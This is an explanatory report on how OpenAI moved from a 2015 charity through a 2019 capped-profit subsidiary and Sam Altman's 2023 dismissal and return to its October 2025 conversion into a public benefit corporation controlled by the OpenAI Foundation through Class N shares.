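# OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation

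## OpenAI's structure before 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A for-profit subsidiary has run the business since 2019, and on 28 October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., took the name OpenAI Foundation. It holds about 26% of OpenAI Group's shares and can appoint the company's directors.

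OpenAI first planned to end its nonprofit's control over the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. How much control the nonprofit kept depends partly on how much it had under the 2019 structure, which was a great deal.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors have an unusual duty. Under the Delaware statute, quoted in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

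### What a charity's board owes, and to whom

A charity has no shareholders or other owners, so nobody can sell it, collect its profits or vote out its board to seek a better return. Its directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026 that a nonprofit's directors must serve it with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said directors oversee the officers and employees who manage the organisation, and one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If they decide that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, it is appropriate to dismiss him. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning the charitable mission, and Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500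 an hour. The fee is a reason for caution about Schizer's opinions on OpenAI's conduct, but hardly about his account of the general rules.

The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that people who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The court also said that an action that clearly threatens those goals is outside the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal interest in it approved it. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, relied heavily on that case in an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring.

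A company's shareholders can sue its directors to enforce their duties, but a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, are often too many and too loosely defined to do the same. American states therefore make the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for enforcing a charity's duties. In *Oberly* the court held that Delaware's attorney general must protect the beneficiaries, and a California statute gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. Both have authority over OpenAI because it is a Delaware corporation with its main operations in California.

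### The charity of 2015

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. They worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading company trying to build AGI. In a May 2015 email, Altman wrote that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it received startup-style pay.

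OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charitable trusts, includes its certificate of incorporation and first bylaws. Under the certificate, the corporation has no stock, and its property is irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purposes. No part of its income or assets may benefit a director or any other private person. If it dissolves, whatever remains after debts goes to another nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose. On the form itself, OpenAI described its goal as research to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

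Under the bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director. No investor, donor or public body had a vote. The members could remove a director at any time, "with or without cause". The board could also remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's employment contract. In 2017 the directors were Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, who was also the charity's president.

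Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million. In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which set out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. It wrote there that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal duty of loyalty and care). It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

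### The capped-profit subsidiary of 2019

Donations would not be enough to fund OpenAI's work. Most of the laboratories it competed with belonged to companies with large cloud computing businesses, and Fortune (2019) pointed out that many of them did not have to pay market rates for server time. Musk, the biggest early donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. OpenAI cited a conflict of interest with the AI work at Tesla, his car company. By then, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff.

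On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits without managing it. The nonprofit acted as general partner through a company it wholly owned, and investors and employees became limited partners. Most of the staff, around 100 people, moved to the new company.

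All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter always came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork began with large purple boxes to that effect. Fried and Reiter reproduce a notice sent to every investor, which warned that they could lose their entire investment. It said they would be wise to see the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

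OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019, the board had eight members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The other five did not, though the charitable foundation of one of them, Reid Hoffman, was among the first investors.

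Each investor agreed in advance to cap their returns at a multiple of their investment, with anything beyond the cap going to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds but did not publish the details of those caps. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would reach the first-round cap only after returning $1 billion. A cap that high would not affect investors if the company were merely successful. It was meant for the outcome OpenAI's founders had in mind, in which they estimated that AGI would produce orders of magnitude more value than the company would ever owe to investors and staff.

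Public benefit corporations already existed in 2019, but OpenAI's founders chose not to use one. When asked why in an online forum on the day of the announcement, Brockman said they had needed to write their own rules: a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns, and full control for the nonprofit.

Microsoft became by far the largest investor. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, took an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and invested another $10 billion in 2023. Its total investment came to $13 billion. GeekWire, reporting from the Musk trial, described a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times that amount. By 2023 the business was held in a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and Microsoft owned 49% of it. The other 51% belonged to a holding company controlled by a subsidiary of the nonprofit.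 The nonprofit, the employees and the other investors held their interests through this holding company. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

### Management-level control

Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned an intermediate company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power "to control and govern the for-profit subsidiary". This arrangement is described in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by the coalition Not For Private Gain. The coalition opposed the restructuring, but its account of the earlier arrangement rests on OpenAI's own description.

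That is different from owning a majority of a company's votes. A shareholder with most of the votes can elect the directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject a merger or other fundamental transaction that they propose. Otherwise the directors run the company, and they owe their duties to the company rather than to whoever elected them. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's view that holding most of the votes is not enough to put a shareholder "in a position of active control".

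The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the business through a company the nonprofit owned, without a second board in between. They could replace the chief executive or slow a release themselves, and in doing so they owed a duty only to the mission. Because the attorneys general had authority over the nonprofit's board, they could also hold it to account for how it managed the business. OpenAI never published the operating agreement that listed the nonprofit's specific powers, so outsiders know less about those powers than about the general principle.

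OpenAI's board had no fiduciary duty to help shareholders earn a return, as Fortune (2023) noted. Fortune also wrote that the board answered to no one. This was nearly right, because nobody outside the board could replace a director, but an attorney general could still act against directors who betrayed the charitable purpose.

In May 2023 Altman testified to a United States Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. He said that the nonprofit had full control, its directors had a duty to the mission, a majority of the board were independent and held no equity, profits were capped, and AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", he said. Six months later the board used its control to remove him as chief executive.

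### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members. Brockman was its chairman, and Altman was OpenAI's chief executive. The other four were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

At noon on Friday 17 November, on a video call that every director except Brockman attended, the board told Altman that he was out, both as chief executive and as a director. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had made the decision. Four of six is a majority, and under the bylaws of 2016 a majority needed no cause. (OpenAI had changed those bylaws in at least one respect since: they allowed seven directors, and the board of 2019 had eight.)

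OpenAI (2023) said in a brief public announcement that the board had conducted a deliberative review and found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The board said it no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but intended him to stay at the company. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit within hours.

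Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from their sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit two and a half years later. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point, and that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley gave similar testimony. She said that the nonprofit's control depended on management keeping the board informed, and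 that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

In one example from press reports, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. Altman and Toner also reportedly quarrelled over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised that of its rival Anthropic. However, the board did not cite any safety incident in its statement.

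Altman denies the charge. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said there had been "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal.

Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. That day it declared its commitment to OpenAI and to Murati. In private it pressed hard for Altman's return, as did other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he could not get a clear reason from the directors. Courthouse News quoted him as saying it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned".

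Senior managers defended Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they were breaching their fiduciary duties, because it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This was defensible under charity law, because the directors had no duty to preserve the company for its own sake, but the reply did not persuade the staff. McCauley testified to hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them that there had been "an evil coup".

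The directors held out through the weekend. They met Anthropic about a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership. Sutskever confirmed this in testimony reported in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and said he was "not excited" about the idea. On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and wrote to employees that removing Altman had been "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

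Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join it to lead a new AI research team. The American Bazaar reported that, by Nadella's account, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal and estimated that hiring Altman, his leadership team and the staff who might follow could cost close to $25 billion. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

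On Monday 20 November, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever said publicly that day that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

The board gave way on 22 November, five days after dismissing Altman, and he returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats then, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors'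 experience with safety. Sutskever and Murati later left OpenAI to start their own AI companies.

The legal structure did not change. The nonprofit still owned OpenAI GP LLC, and the new directors had the same powers over the business as their predecessors, including the power to dismiss its chief executive.

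## From the plan to end nonprofit control to the October 2025 deal

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI was raising money from investors who expected it to change its legal structure. On 2 October 2024 it announced a funding round of $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital deal at the time, at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital, which had led the investors pressing for Altman's return, led the round, and Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank also took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), OpenAI planned to shift to a for-profit structure, and the investors could ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years. Repaying them would have been hard. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year.

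OpenAI later described the condition more narrowly. In an April 2025 court filing quoted in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote that investors had insisted on a way out of their commitments, or on repayment with interest, if it "fails to simplify its capital structure". A company's capital structure is the set of claims that investors hold on its profits and assets. OpenAI could simplify those claims without changing who controlled the company, and the eventual compromise depended on this.

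Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round. She was acting on news that OpenAI intended to convert, since it did not publish a detailed plan until late December. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

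### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) set out its board's plan in a blog post. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine. The nonprofit would then hire its own leaders and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

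OpenAI never wrote in the post that the nonprofit would lose control, but the plan gave the nonprofit no part in running the business. The Delaware Department of Justice later described the plan as a proposal to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities.

OpenAI's main reason for the plan was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI wrote that it needed "to raise more capital than we'd imagined". It said investors were willing to provide the money, but for sums that large they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Unlike the capped interests OpenAI offered in 2019, ordinary shares have no limit on returns, and investors know how to value and sell them.

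OpenAI also objected that, under the existing structure, its board could not directly consider investors' interests. This went further than the argument about capital, because investors in a PBC would get a more familiar kind of share and its directors would also have to consider their interests.

OpenAI argued that the nonprofit would gain too. It said the existing structure did not easily allow the nonprofit to do more than control the business, but shares in a successful company would make it "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". OpenAI also said it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". This view helps explain the appeal of the exchange, because under the profit caps the nonprofit would receive its largest payments only if AGI produced enormous profits, while a charity with valuable shares could start spending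 much sooner.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he asked how OpenAI would divide the voting rights. He also worried that the PBC would have too much room to become a "normal company" with a well-funded nonprofit alongside it. He thought the mission had to govern decisions about the products themselves, such as pricing and safety measures.

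Two days after the post, Business Standard reported, Jennings informed the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she was reviewing the proposed changes.

### The March 2025 ruling and SoftBank's condition

Musk had filed that lawsuit in August 2024. He then asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting before a trial. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win and that he would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. He argued that his donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use the money only for a particular purpose.

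Gonzalez Rogers refused the request on 4 March 2025 in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Musk had no contract or gift document that set conditions on his donations, so he relied on emails. In September 2017 he had written to the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI countered with evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, and called Musk's chance of winning on this claim "a toss-up".

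OpenAI won the ruling, but parts of the reasoning went against it. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if a trust did exist, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes significant and irreparable harm. She also offered a trial on the question in the autumn of 2025, though the case did not reach a jury until 2026. In her view, Musk's February offer of $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

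In April 2025, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Attorney General Bonta's office did not see how the lawsuit served the state's public interest. The court had refused Musk's request for an injunction and a trial was at least months away, so the state reviews were the most immediate obstacle to the plan.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had gained a much larger financial reason to restructure. On 31 March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), $10 billion would arrive in April. Another $30 billion would follow in December if OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by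 early 2026. Otherwise, the December payment would be $10 billion.

A waterfall is the order in which a company pays its profits to the groups with a claim on them. OpenAI's waterfall depended on its profit caps. SoftBank's published condition therefore concerned who would get the money and left open who would control the company. OpenAI still planned to change both. In a report on the same funding round, Fortune (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the restructuring would make the for-profit independent of the nonprofit by the end of the year.

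### The argument for keeping nonprofit control

Three groups of opponents went to the authorities in April 2025. On 9 April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two days later, 12 former OpenAI employees asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file a brief supporting Musk. The third group, Not For Private Gain, addressed an open letter dated 17 April to both attorneys general. When the letter became public on 23 April, Goldman (2025) reported more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. The signatories also included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, all Nobel laureates.

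The former employees wrote that they had joined OpenAI partly because of its structure. One of them, Rosie Campbell, later testified at the Musk trial. Their lawyer, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, also signed the open letter. According to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, they argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role, and would betray the employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments. The judge did not accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions then before her.

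In response to the former employees, OpenAI said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same". This did not address their objection to the nonprofit's loss of control, because a nonprofit can continue to exist with the same mission after it loses control of a business.

Not For Private Gain made the fullest case, starting with the wording of OpenAI's purpose. Under its certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one way of pursuing that purpose. The coalition quoted Brockman, who said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", and the Charter, which says OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. So a change could make OpenAI more likely to build AGI first and still be bad for the mission.

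The coalition then argued that control of the business serves this purpose in a way that nothing else the nonprofit owns can. It went through the safeguards Altman had described to the Senate in 2023 and the Charter's promise to help a safer project.

According to the coalition, the December plan would end the mission's priority over profit, the leadership's enforceable duty to the mission, and the nonprofit's default ownership of AGI. Press reports suggested that it would also remove the profit caps. OpenAI had not said whether the board would keep its independent majority or whether the Charter's promise would stand. Losing the enforceable duty mattered especially because no one can enforce a duty to the public against a PBC's directors. Only shareholders can sue them, and shareholders have a financial reason to want directors to give returns more weight.

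The coalition also argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. A charity must use its assets for the particular purpose for which it received them, and health care, education and science are worthwhile but different purposes. The nonprofit could spend its new wealth on influencing how others develop AGI, but no amount would buy it as much influence as it already had over one of the leading developers. The coalition compared the plan to a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. It also doubted that OpenAI was offering to pay anything for control, because the nonprofit would receive shares in exchange for its existing financial interest, and OpenAI had put no separate value on the control the nonprofit would give up.

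The coalition concluded from these premises that the board had no legal power to approve the plan on any terms. It relied on the rule in *Oberly v. Kirby* on actions that threaten a charity's purpose.

The premise about control is the most open to challenge, because the value of control depends on what the nonprofit controls. If OpenAI could not raise enough capital under the old structure and fell far behind its rivals, the nonprofit would fully control a company with little influence over AGI. The coalition replied that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its competitors, and that the best reason to believe so was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the restructuring would remove. In its letter, the coalition also accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests to meet a release date and breaking a promise to give 20% of its computing power to its AGI safety team.

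That reply is persuasive against the claim that OpenAI deserves to win whatever its structure. It is less persuasive against the more modest claim that a nonprofit with somewhat weaker control of a leading company might do more good than one with full control of a minor company. That more modest claim depended largely on whether OpenAI really had to choose between control and capital. The coalition's most effective point was that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps, but not why removing them required ending the nonprofit's control.

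OpenAI's remaining complaint was that the board could not directly consider investors' interests. The coalition answered that the board could already consider them whenever doing so advanced the mission, and was barred only from favouring investors at the mission's expense.

The signatories also thought the existing arrangement was inadequate, because its safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's managers from trying to remove those safeguards. The coalition therefore asked the attorneys general to ensure that the nonprofit's board had independent directors, relevant expertise, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management. McCauley's testimony that the directors of 2023 doubted what Altman was telling them supports the view that the existing arrangement was inadequate.

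### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter became public, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, announced in OpenAI (2025) that OpenAI would "continue to be overseen and controlled by that nonprofit". The for-profit would still become a PBC with the same mission, and the nonprofit would control it and be a large shareholder.

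OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI would have a normal capital structure "where everyone has stock". This reasoning is a little odd, because if competition kept OpenAI's profits modest, investors would never reach a cap of 100 times their money, and the cap would not reduce their returns. The argument works better for investors in later rounds, who may have had much lower caps, and for those who found the arrangement too unfamiliar to price.

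Both OpenAI and the Delaware Department of Justice credit the attorneys general with a part in the reversal. Taylor wrote that the board made its decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and after "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. The Delaware department wrote that OpenAI changed course "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither account covers what the officials asked for in private or whether they threatened to sue. They had the power to sue, and the Delaware department lists the nonprofit's control over the PBC among the issues Jennings had focused on since her review began. OpenAI would probably have gone ahead with the December plan if the two offices had been willing to accept it.

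OpenAI may have had another reason to keep some power with the nonprofit. The *Financial Times* had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in its response to the new plan. Such rights would protect the existing management, as well as the mission, from an unwelcome buyer.

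The coalition said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction". Its main complaint was that OpenAI had not explained what "control" would mean. If control meant only having enough votes to elect the PBC's directors, the nonprofit would lose the management-level control it had held since 2019. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss those directors. The mission would also lose its priority over profit, because a PBC's directors normally have to balance the two.

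The coalition therefore asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It also asked them to give the nonprofit at least the powers it had held under the old operating agreement, or to create an equally strong and independent means of enforcement.

Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers gave more detail in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta about the petition of 9 April. They wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including a change to the mission or a sale of the company.

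The lawyers defended the rest of the restructuring by pointing to competitors. Musk's AI company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, a few companies with no charitable mission might control AGI. They also said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. The lawyers did not name the investors who declined, and OpenAI had just arranged the largest private technology funding round on record. But SoftBank's terms confirm the claim about conditions, since $20 billion depended on the restructuring.

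On the law, they replied that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit, and that OpenAI had never diverted those to private use. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser. They also accused the petitioners of asking Bonta to block "a restructuring that is not being contemplated". That description was correct by 15 May, but when the petitioners wrote on 9 April, OpenAI's published plan was still for the PBC to run and control the business.

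By this stage OpenAI was no longer arguing that it needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise capital. It still wanted a board that answered partly to investors, and its lawyers presented the PBC directors' duty to balance different interests as providing "accountability to investors and other stakeholders". So the nonprofit would choose the directors, but they would have a different duty from the nonprofit's own board.

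### The negotiations from May to October

OpenAI still had to agree on the details with the attorneys general and with Microsoft, its largest investor. In April, Not For Private Gain had cited reports that the two companies were discussing whether to lift the restriction on Microsoft's access to AGI, and they had lifted it by the time the deal closed. Microsoft's capped interest in the old operating company became a 27% stake in OpenAI Group.

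The differences between the lawyers' letter of 15 May and the final terms suggest what the attorneys general obtained over the summer. In the letter, OpenAI had already offered the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove directors, a veto over major changes, and access to the company's technology and staff. The Delaware Department of Justice lists several commitments that do not appear in the letter. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. The safety committee stays with the nonprofit's board and can halt the release of a model. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the PBC's board. The PBC must use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission, and OpenAI must give Jennings advance notice of significant governance changes.

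Jennings made these terms conditions of her decision not to object, though OpenAI might have volunteered some of them. A lawyer in her office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain, which counted 20 concessions to the two states. The coalition had wanted the mission to come first in every decision, but the attorneys general secured that only for safety and security, not for other matters on which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

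In October, SoftBank's board approved the last $22.5 billion of its own share of the investment, provided that OpenAI completed a restructuring that would open the way to an eventual stock market listing, according to Muppidi's *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, about two months before the money was due. SoftBank paid on 26 December, according to its announcement, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank's condition had never required the nonprofit to give up control, and the payment confirmed that OpenAI could raise this much without that part of the December plan.

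After a review of more than a year, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on the day of the closing and described "a long and intensive negotiation". California set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the talks and was better for them. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, complained in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". Not For Private Gain still considered the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

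### The deal of 28 October 2025

Under the final terms, OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation. OpenAI replaced the capped profit interests with shares that have no profit cap, and the Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps. In return, the Foundation received shares in OpenAI Group and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI Group's own board now governs the rest of the business.

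At the closing, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. Among them, SoftBank has the largest known stake, about 11% after its December payment.

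## The power to appoint and remove directors

The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, and Microsoft cannot appoint any, even though Microsoft had a slightly larger stake than the Foundation after the recapitalization. OpenAI and both attorneys general describe this as the Foundation keeping control, but people use "control" to mean several different powers.

Owning most of a company's shares, choosing its board and running its business are separate powers. Even a shareholder with a very small stake can have a special right to choose the board, and that right need not include any say over the budget or products. The nonprofit could run OpenAI's business until October 2025. It now chooses the board but owns far less than half of the shares and no longer manages the business, although one of its committees can overrule the company on safety and security.

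### Class N shares

The Foundation's power over the board comes from Class N shares, a special class that only it holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole". Delaware News (2025) gives Delaware's condition in similar terms, with "sole" again applied only to appointments. Other shareholders can remove directors too. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation can replace directors "at any time".

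Class N may consist of just one share. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reports that the company may issue 17,870,000,001 common shares, and the one share above the round number is probably the Class N share. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, also refer to a single special share. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations that has criticised the restructuring. They note that Class N is separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still choose the board.

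While the Foundation holds Class N, OpenAI Group also needs its written approval to do any of the following, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum:

- amend the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines
- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission
- agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (in venture capital contracts, usually a merger or sale that gives the company new owners) or a sale of material assets
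- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue shares that can vote on the election of directors, except that it may authorise more Class B shares and may issue them to pay for acquisitions or in similar deals
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N.

Apart from the veto over selling the company or its assets, these approvals mainly protect the existing mission and governance structure. The Foundation can stop OpenAI Group from rewriting the mission or creating another class of shares with power over the board, but it cannot use the approvals to make the company take a particular action.

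### Decisions outside the Foundation's approval

The list does not include the company's budget, its products and prices, its contracts for computing power, its lobbying or the hiring of its chief executive. To raise money, OpenAI Group needs approval to sell investors new shares that carry a vote on directors, but not to borrow or to sell shares without that vote. The approval requirements might be somewhat broader, since the memorandum leaves the details to other documents and does not describe the contents of the Corporate Governance Guidelines.

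The most important power the Foundation lacks is the power to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors were enough to dismiss Altman. OpenAI Group's board now makes that decision, and the bylaws of October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026). That short account draws on court documents from the Musk trial, which included an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert witness.

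At the closing, OpenAI Group's board had seven voting directors: Altman and six people from outside the company. If only those six count, four votes would remove Altman, so he would need three supporters to keep his job. Drecksler wrote that he would need only two directors besides himself, which does not quite fit the rule.

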